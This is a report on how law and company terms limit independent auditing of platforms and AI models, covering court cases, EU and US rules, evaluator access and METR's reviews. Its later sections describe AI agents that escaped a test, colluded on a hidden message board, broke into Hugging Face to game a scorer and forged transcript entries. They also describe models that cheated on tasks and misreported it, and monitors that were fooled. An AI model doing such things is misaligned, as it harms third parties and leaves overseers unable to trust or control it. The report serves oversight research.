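US courts have mostly dealt with whether auditors may test a system without permission, in cases about hacking and contracts. Auditors who want an operator's data need a law that obliges the operator to supply it, and the European Union has done more to provide one, by giving some researchers a right to data from large platforms.

### Hacking law and fake accounts

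For years, the main legal threat to US auditors was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from 1984. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding one's permitted access, and it covers essentially any computer connected to the internet. Many websites ban fake accounts in their terms of service. If breaking those terms made a visit unauthorised, an auditor who signed up as an invented job seeker would be committing a crime.

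Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, two of the computer scientists who audited pymetrics, went to court over this with other researchers in 2016. They planned to post invented jobs and candidates, each labelled as not real, on hiring websites such as LinkedIn and Monster to check whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. The government argued that the researchers faced no credible threat of prosecution, but a senior Justice Department official testified that a prosecution on similar facts was not "impossible". Mislove said the risk to students who worked on the project was a major concern.

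In *Sandvig v. Barr*, Judge John Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in March 2020 that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. Because this made the planned research legal under the Act, Bates did not decide whether the Constitution also protects it. The ruling does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as the law firm ZwillGen noted in *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020). Website owners can also still sue for breach of contract, according to Engadget's *Court finds algorithm bias studies don't violate US anti-hacking law* (2020).

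The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in June 2021, in a case about a police officer who had taken money to search a police database. By six votes to three, it held that people who may obtain information for one purpose do not break the Act by obtaining it for another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The majority described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a part of a system (Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*). By that reasoning, an auditor who reads a page open to every user commits no crime under the Act, whatever the purpose.

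The court did not decide whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, can make access off limits, or whether a contract can too. The digital-rights group EFF reads the opinion as suggesting that companies cannot easily turn a breach of their terms into a crime by drafting them cleverly. Auditors who get around a login or a block are in a weaker legal position. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but a later administration could withdraw that policy. It was also written for people who look for security flaws, not for people who measure discrimination.

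### Bans, contract claims and legal bills

An operator can stop an audit that relies on user accounts by disabling them, without going to court. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of the researchers who ran the project, which also cut off their access to Facebook's research tools. Facebook said the extension collected people's data without permission and linked the ban to its 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research, which removed Facebook's legal justification but did not oblige it to restore the accounts.

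In July 2023, X Corp. sued CCDH, the campaign group that later counted Grok's images, for breach of contract. For a report published that February, CCDH had used a program to collect 9,615 public posts from ten accounts that Twitter had banned and then reinstated. It estimated that the ten accounts would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue. X argued that when CCDH opened an account in 2019, it agreed not to scrape the site. X claimed tens of millions of dollars in lost revenue from advertisers who had paused their spending.

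In *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024), Judge Breyer dismissed X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). X's losses came from advertisers' reactions to the report, and X would have lost nothing if CCDH had collected the posts without publishing findings. US law makes it hard to recover damages caused by speech, and X had not claimed that the report was defamatory. Breyer also found that CCDH could not have foreseen such losses in 2019, before Elon Musk bought the company and reinstated the accounts.

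X then offered to add the cost of investigating the scraping and preventing more of it, which it estimated at tens of thousands of dollars and possibly 100 hours or more of staff time. Breyer refused because CCDH had collected only public posts through the site's own search tool and had described its method in the report, which left little to investigate.

The ruling protects auditors less than the result suggests. Breyer did not decide whether CCDH had broken the terms, or whether a company can enforce such terms against research. He also relied on the small scale of CCDH's collection, which he contrasted with commercial scraping of millions of records, which can slow a site's servers. An audit that sends many thousands of automated requests could fall between the two. An auditor who opens an account today might also find it harder to argue that X's losses were unforeseeable, though the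 argument about speech would still apply.

In *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*, law professor Goldman questions the reasoning on foreseeability. Goldman suggests that the judge may have confused whether a breach caused any harm with how to calculate the damages.

X also brought a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, alleging that CCDH had used a login borrowed from another charity to access data X had licensed to an analytics company, Brandwatch. A private claim under the Act requires a loss of at least $5,000 in a year, and EFF explains that the loss must be technological, such as damage to data or computers. X had not shown such a loss, so Breyer did not rule on whether using the borrowed login was illegal. Auditors who use somebody else's credentials therefore still take a legal risk.

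X appealed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 30 September 2026 and had not ruled by early December, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The judges appeared sceptical of X's case. One questioned its claim for damages, and another doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information (Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*).

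CCDH has won so far, but the case has lasted more than three years. CCDH also benefited from a California law that lets judges quickly dismiss weak claims over speech on public issues. That law does not apply to federal claims, and a company can sue outside California. X pursued defamation claims against another critic, Media Matters, in several places for 15 months before Media Matters tried to combine them in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters' Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025). The appeals court found that Media Matters had waited too long and lifted an order blocking X's lawsuit in Ireland (Varona, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*, 2025).

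Lawsuits can also discourage researchers who have not been sued. Breyer cites a 2023 survey of 167 researchers that found that more than 100 studies of X had been stopped, delayed or redirected. Over half of those interviewed said they feared X would sue them over their findings or data. Other changes at X, including the price of its data, may also have disrupted these studies, so the survey does not isolate the effect of the lawsuits.

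### Terms of service for AI models

Anyone can query a public chatbot, but they must first accept the company's terms. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited some form of "platform abuse", which often included getting around a model's safeguards. Auditors do this when they test whether the safeguards work.

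Some bans on harmful uses could also prevent tests for harm. OpenAI prohibited using its models to predict, from personal traits or profiling alone, whether someone will commit a crime. An auditor testing such predictions for racial bias might have to break this rule by requesting them. Anthropic prohibited systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI required its approval for any national-security use, but Davidson and colleagues found no link to a procedure for getting it. Google spread its rules over several documents, so it was difficult even to establish which ones applied.

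The review covers the companies' written terms, not how they enforce them. Davidson and colleagues did not interview researchers, and a company may tolerate work that its terms forbid. But an auditor cannot plan a long study around that tolerance, since the company can close the auditor's account or change the terms at any time. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

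A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits or account bans. In 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked AI companies for both kinds of protection, and more than 350 people signed an open letter in support. Some companies had already promised not to sue security researchers who followed their disclosure rules. Such a promise does not protect auditors who study bias rather than security, and it does not stop an automated filter from closing an auditor's account.

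The broadest protection that several large companies have accepted is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators they give access to under the Code. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse users' data, and must follow a disclosure policy. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed that chapter, but Meta refused to sign the Code. An auditor who opens an account without being given access under the Code is still subject to the ordinary terms of service.

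### Rights to data under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children. The Act gives several groups different access to the companies' systems.

| Article | Who benefits | What the platform has to provide |
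|---|---|---|
| 27 | Users | The main factors behind its recommendations, in plain language |
| 37 | Auditors whom the platform hires | What they need for a yearly audit of compliance |
| 40(3) | Regulators | An explanation of how its algorithms work |
| 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Non-public data needed to study systemic risks |
| 40(12) | Qualifying researchers, including those at non-profits | Data that is already public on the platform |

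The yearly audits are compulsory, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor still depends on the company it audits for future income, as in private hiring audits. The same firm may not audit a platform for more than ten years in a row, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

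Article 40(4) removes the operator's veto over who may study its platform. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and data security and sends the platform a formal request. The detailed rules took effect only in October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it does not have the data or if supplying the data would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide what the researchers need.

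The right is limited to researchers who belong to a research organisation, which excludes many journalists, and to data concerning systemic risks in the EU. Researchers must also describe the data they want before they see it, so they can miss useful data, as Meta's academic partners did in 2020. Davidson and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the Act's data-access rules cover chatbots and other language models.

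Article 40(12) is closer to what CCDH did, because it concerns public posts. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act for the misleading design of its paid blue checkmark, faults in its ad database, and its failure to give researchers proper access to public data. The Commission objected, among other things, that X's terms prohibited qualifying researchers from scraping public posts. X had based its contract claim against CCDH in California on the same kind of clause. An auditor's legal position can therefore depend heavily on where the auditor works and which risks the study concerns.

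### What X's published code leaves out

Vetted researchers may eventually ask for source code as well as data. The Act does not mention source code, but nothing in Article 40(4) excludes it. X voluntarily published much of the code behind its "For You" feed in 2023 and released a major update in 2025. That code is one way to judge how useful such access would be. Musk said in 2023 that the release would let outsiders determine "with reasonable accuracy" what X would probably show to users.

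Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how far the 2025 version allows this. The code has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in order, so they started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. They ignored code that the current system never runs. The tracing led them to 13 pieces that X had not published. They also sorted the parts of the system into four classes by how much an outsider can inspect.

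| Class | What an auditor can see | Example | Missing pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The rule and its settings | Posts older than 48 hours are removed | 0 |
| II | The rule but not the settings in use | Weights for likes, replies and other reactions | 3 |
| III | That the code calls another system, but not how that system works | The model that predicts users' reactions | 6 |
| IV | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into feeds | 4 |

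The parts that decide which posts people see, and in what order, are mostly in the two least visible classes. For each of about 1,700 candidate posts, a model that X has not published predicts the probability of 15 reactions, such as a like or a reply. The code then calculates a score:

score = (w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + w₁₅ × p₁₅) × adjustments

Each p is the probability of a reaction and each w is its weight. X published the formula, but every weight in the code is set to zero and the real values are stored elsewhere. The code does show some default adjustments, which X can also change. For example, it multiplies the score of a reply from someone the user does not follow by 0.75 twice, which leaves 56% of the score.

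Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If both reactions have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.08, so A ranks higher. In 2023 X published weights under which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, A scores 0.37 and B scores 0.86, so B ranks higher. An auditor who has the formula without the current weights cannot tell which kind of post X favours.

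The same gap makes it unclear whether paying users get more reach. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by four for their followers and by two for other people. The 2025 version no longer applies those multipliers, but the unpublished model still receives each author's checkmark status. Bekavac and Mayer could establish that the checkmark may affect ranking, but not whether it raises a post's score or by how much.

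The 2025 update also lets Grok label posts, for instance as spam, low quality or politically left or right. According to comments in the code, the political label is used only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the published code that contradicts this. If a logging setting is on, the system records how many left- and right-labelled posts it showed to each user. Bekavac and Mayer could not determine whether unpublished systems use those records. Publishing Grok's instructions would only partly help an auditor, because a language model can label the same post differently on another run. The auditor would also need the labels X had stored.

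Old code can also mislead an auditor. X had left parts of the 2023 system in the release, including 36 references to settings that are no longer defined. If Bekavac and Mayer had not checked which code still runs, they would have reported mechanisms that X had stopped using. The release is also a snapshot of a system that, according to Musk in 2023, changes every day or two. Nobody outside X can confirm that it runs the code it published. X released a rewritten version in January 2026, which the study did not cover.

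The code was still useful, mainly because it shows researchers what to ask for. A vetted researcher could now request the 30 weights in use, or the scores of otherwise identical posts with and without a checkmark. Outside experiments on X have shown that its algorithm can affect users' opinions, and these records could help identify which part of the algorithm causes this.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

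New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, was one of the first laws to require audits of a particular kind of algorithm. It applies to employers who use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must test the tool before its first use and every year afterwards, and the employer must publish a summary. The fine is up to $1,500 per violation, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

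The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favours people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The data should come from real use, but the auditor can use test data if there are too few real cases. Employers that share a vendor can pool their records, though pooling can hide large gaps for particular jobs, as it did in the records of pymetrics's real applicants. The law does not set a minimum ratio between groups, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool. It also does not require tests for age or disability, or evidence that the tool identifies good workers.

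Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the institute Data & Society had students search the websites of 391 employers in early 2024. The students found 18 audit summaries (5%) and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. These figures do not measure compliance, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that the law does not apply.

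Enforcement has depended largely on complaints, and the city received only two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to an audit by the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. Candidates rarely know that a tool has screened them, so they have little reason to complain. The city's own review of 32 companies found one possible violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

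The EU's Digital Services Act and New York City's Local Law 144 both require yearly audits by outsiders. The EU requirement applies to a short public list of companies, but New York's regulator first has to find out which employers are using a covered tool, because the law does not require them to register.

### Laws on frontier models

Governments have also begun to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. None of the main laws gives independent researchers a right to test these models the way the Digital Services Act gives them a right to platform data.

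| | In force in December 2026? | Outside evaluation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | The Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint experts | Through an API or other means, including source code |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that sign | Expected, with exceptions | Includes versions with the fewest safeguards |
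| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Optional, but developers must disclose its extent | Not specified |
| New York's RAISE Act | No; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Optional | Not specified |

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail, and to report serious incidents. Developers can run these evaluations themselves. If the documents a developer supplies are not enough to judge whether it has complied, or if there are signs of a systemic risk, the European Commission can demand access to the model and evaluate it directly or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is stronger than anything a private auditor can negotiate, but only the Commission can decide to use it.

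The Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders, in addition to their own staff, evaluate a new model. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for suitable evaluators and find none. After release, they should also give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and to its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering.

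The Code calls for evaluators to have access that is adequate for the purpose, but it does not fix the number of evaluators, the length of the tests or how much of the model's internals evaluators may inspect. The developer initially decides what is adequate. A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act but can propose its own way of doing so.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computation must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Each violation of the law can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

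Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the definition is narrow and centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The duty to report therefore did not apply to an incident described by Goyal and colleagues, in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law did not require an outside investigation either, so OpenAI could set the terms of the one that took place.

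New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The act will require large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days if the incident poses no immediate danger to life. New York will also create an office within its financial regulator to oversee these developers. Both laws let developers decide whether outsiders may test their models and what those outsiders may see, although bills now before Congress would require audits.

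## What outside evaluators of frontier models have been allowed to see

The laws on frontier models mostly leave outside testing to the developer, so what evaluators have seen depends largely on what each company offered. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work. Outside groups run their own tests on a model or review the methods behind OpenAI's tests, and specialists such as biologists try the model on tasks from their field and score the results.

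### Access before a release

Evaluators usually get between a few days and a few weeks to test a model. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, seven days with GPT-4.5 in 2025 and three weeks with GPT-5 later that year, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. miclchen's list, compiled with the help of an AI model, covers only releases for which somebody disclosed the length of access, so typical times may differ.

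An evaluator given too little time with a model can end up with nothing to report. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

What evaluators can find also depends on which version of the model they test. A developer often shares a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and may keep changing the model and its safeguards until launch. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards and that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. But UK AISI could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

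An evaluator who tests a model with its safety filters on learns what a member of the public could get from it. Turning the filters off shows what the model is able to do, which matters if someone later finds a way around them. Some developers also share a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, however harmful.

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared the access developers gave outside evaluators, relying partly on the companies' own survey answers.

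| Developer | Longest continuous access | Deepest access to a model | Publication by evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not stated | Early version, through an API | After company review, with possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Needs approval for work before release; free for tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind | Three to five weeks | Normal model, filters off | Not stated; company staff write up the results |
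| xAI | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | After company review, with possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Not stated | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Free once the model is out |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models it looked at. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them what they saw. Most of the five companies said they could avoid storing evaluators' prompts and the model's answers. This protects the evaluators and also the tests, since a developer that kept the questions could train its next model to do well on them.

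### Who approves the report

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators must submit any publication for written approval, which OpenAI says it uses to check confidentiality and accuracy. The excerpts also treat as confidential the outputs of any unreleased model version and anything the evaluator discovered by using it. Developers rarely release the versions without safeguards, so the results that reveal most about a model's abilities can remain confidential even after launch. By contrast, pymetrics could read its auditors' report 30 days early but had no right to edit it. OpenAI offers to pay evaluators, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

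For its October 2025 review of gpt-oss-120b, METR read a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of tests on an earlier model, and questioned OpenAI's researchers. It did not test the model itself. OpenAI planned to release the model's weights, which would let anyone retrain it, so its staff retrained copies to see how much help a malicious user could get from the model with biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

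Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights at all. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR counted eight as carried out and one as partly addressed.

In the partly addressed recommendation, METR had asked what results would lead OpenAI to classify a model as having "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers a model dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally, but it didn't disclose them or the reasons for them. METR could therefore check how OpenAI had measured the model, but not whether the results were high enough to cause concern.

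OpenAI also had to approve METR's account of the review. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request because OpenAI considered early drafts confidential. The passage compared the published paper with the draft on the same recommendation about thresholds. Readers can see that METR was dissatisfied on this point, but not what OpenAI changed.

### Four companies and no veto

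*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that tests timed to a release come late, because developers first use their newest models internally for weeks or months. In early 2026, METR tried assessing companies rather than a single model. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR private information about how it used and monitored AI, as well as access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

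METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and they saw a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But they could redact or anonymise any private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could also withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If companies with worse records were more likely to withdraw, the published findings would be too favourable.

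METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement, though it stands by its conclusions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the company more than the reverse.

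Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution. It would skew the report only if METR held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones, and outsiders can't check this without seeing the omitted claims.

The access allowed firmer conclusions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the result as a limit on the risk, without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. For example, METR learned enough about the models' design to establish that none of the companies' most capable models could reason at length without writing the reasoning down. An outsider who saw only the models' answers could not have established this. Because the reasoning is written down, monitors can probably catch harmful plans by reading it. But METR relied on the companies' word for some facts, such as that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable.

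In a separate project, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in how OpenAI monitors its agents.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, after the Frontier Risk Report, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release under a standard nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve the result. METR had access to the final model, a version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought.

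METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that showed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

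| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, based partly on test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

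OpenAI had also told METR about model misbehaviour it had detected inside the company. METR found this reassuring, reasoning that a company that catches and reports such incidents would probably catch more serious ones. But it warned that a future model with fewer known incidents might just be better at avoiding detection, and that a test before release could not establish whether it was.

METR said its review "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and reports no changes to its conclusions or tone.

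### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR published that assessment on 26 June. OpenAI says that on the same day, agents it was running gained administrator access to one of its internal software repositories. Agents then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

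The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR therefore made the company's monitoring look stronger than it was. The comparison is inexact because METR had praised OpenAI's monitoring of models in internal use, whereas these agents were taking a test. But an evaluator who hears only about the incidents a company noticed cannot estimate how many it missed.

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms and their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

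| Term | What the investigators had | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits | They could read only a small part of the material themselves |
| Questions | Seven, including one that OpenAI added | They could not pursue other questions |
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts with raw chains of thought, and a copy of the agents' messages | OpenAI staff collected the records |
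| Staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers | They could ask how OpenAI had assembled the data |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model involved | They could not rerun the main model under different conditions |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free API use | The analysis depended on OpenAI's service |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything not already public | The public report quotes 30 passages of raw reasoning, while the private one had over 100 |

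OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit known software flaws, and had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The transcripts also showed that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked. They had figured out how to produce the test's answers within hours, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Many news reports had wrongly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

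Hugging Face could document the break-in from its own systems, and published a technical account on 29 July. But it did not have the message board or the agents' reasoning, so it could not have shown how many agents took part or why.

OpenAI also asked whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour, and it probably had. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the way the instructions require, and agents with impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI's own analysis also suggests this. According to Forlini, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%.

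### How far the investigators could trust the records

For their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how agents carried out an attack, but it shows little about agents that used the board without taking part. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts. This set, which overlapped with the first, was selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

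The investigators then tested whether the larger set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. But most of the transcripts were missing small parts, so the set recorded only a little over 90% of that activity. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check would not have detected anything missing from both.

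The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence by creating false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Auditors of a hospital's sepsis model don't have to consider this kind of tampering.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had carried out about 5% of the activity under investigation. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand and saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

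### Objections to the terms

The investigators could not examine whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The scope also excluded agents' use of similar message boards in training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

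Critics called the team too small and the questions too narrow for an incident of this size. They objected to the use of a model that had taken part in the attack, and argued that a company that can redact a report should not get credit for an independent investigation. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected the idea that trade secrets prevent fuller access. She said outsiders already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

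Wijk and colleagues reply that OpenAI was forthcoming. It twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data, and it raised the limit on their use of its models tenfold. They say they could not have covered the material in the time available without AI help. They also say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it. One noted redaction concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the attack, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

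These replies answer the complaint about missing data better than the complaint about scope. More transcripts from July could not show how the behaviour developed in training. It is reasonable to lock away a model that has just helped attack another company, but while it stays locked nobody can rerun it with different instructions to find out what caused the behaviour.

The investigators also disclose a conflict of their own. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this concern affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims.

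OpenAI's own investigation partly answers some of the excluded questions. It found that the company's training may have inadvertently reinforced the behaviour, because some agents were rewarded after exploiting their environment in unintended ways, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

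Evidence of a wider pattern came from a public German wiki that agents had taken over and used to share ways around restrictions. The Next Web reports that about half the accounts had names implying a link to OpenAI, and that public server logs show much of the traffic coming from the Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI relies on. Neither fact proves who ran the agents, since anyone can pick such a name or rent the same service. But in September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, according to Fortune (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

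Alabama's attorney general has since sent OpenAI a subpoena, which the company cannot decline in the way it declined the lawmakers' questions.

### Tests of released models

Once a model is public, evaluators can test it without negotiating access, though they must still accept the developer's terms of service. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It publishes results for 78 models on up to 17 tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

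OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often of the 20 models tested, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

Differences near the top of the ranking may mean little. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but not a rate of 50% or more.

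Cheating rates also depend heavily on the tasks. UK AISI tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking exercises and found that they tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more than any other public model in METR's tests, but in UK AISI's its rate was 12.6%, lower than the older GPT-5.4's 14.1%. When UK AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious, they did not consistently admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Evaluators therefore need a record of what a model did, because they cannot rely on its own account.

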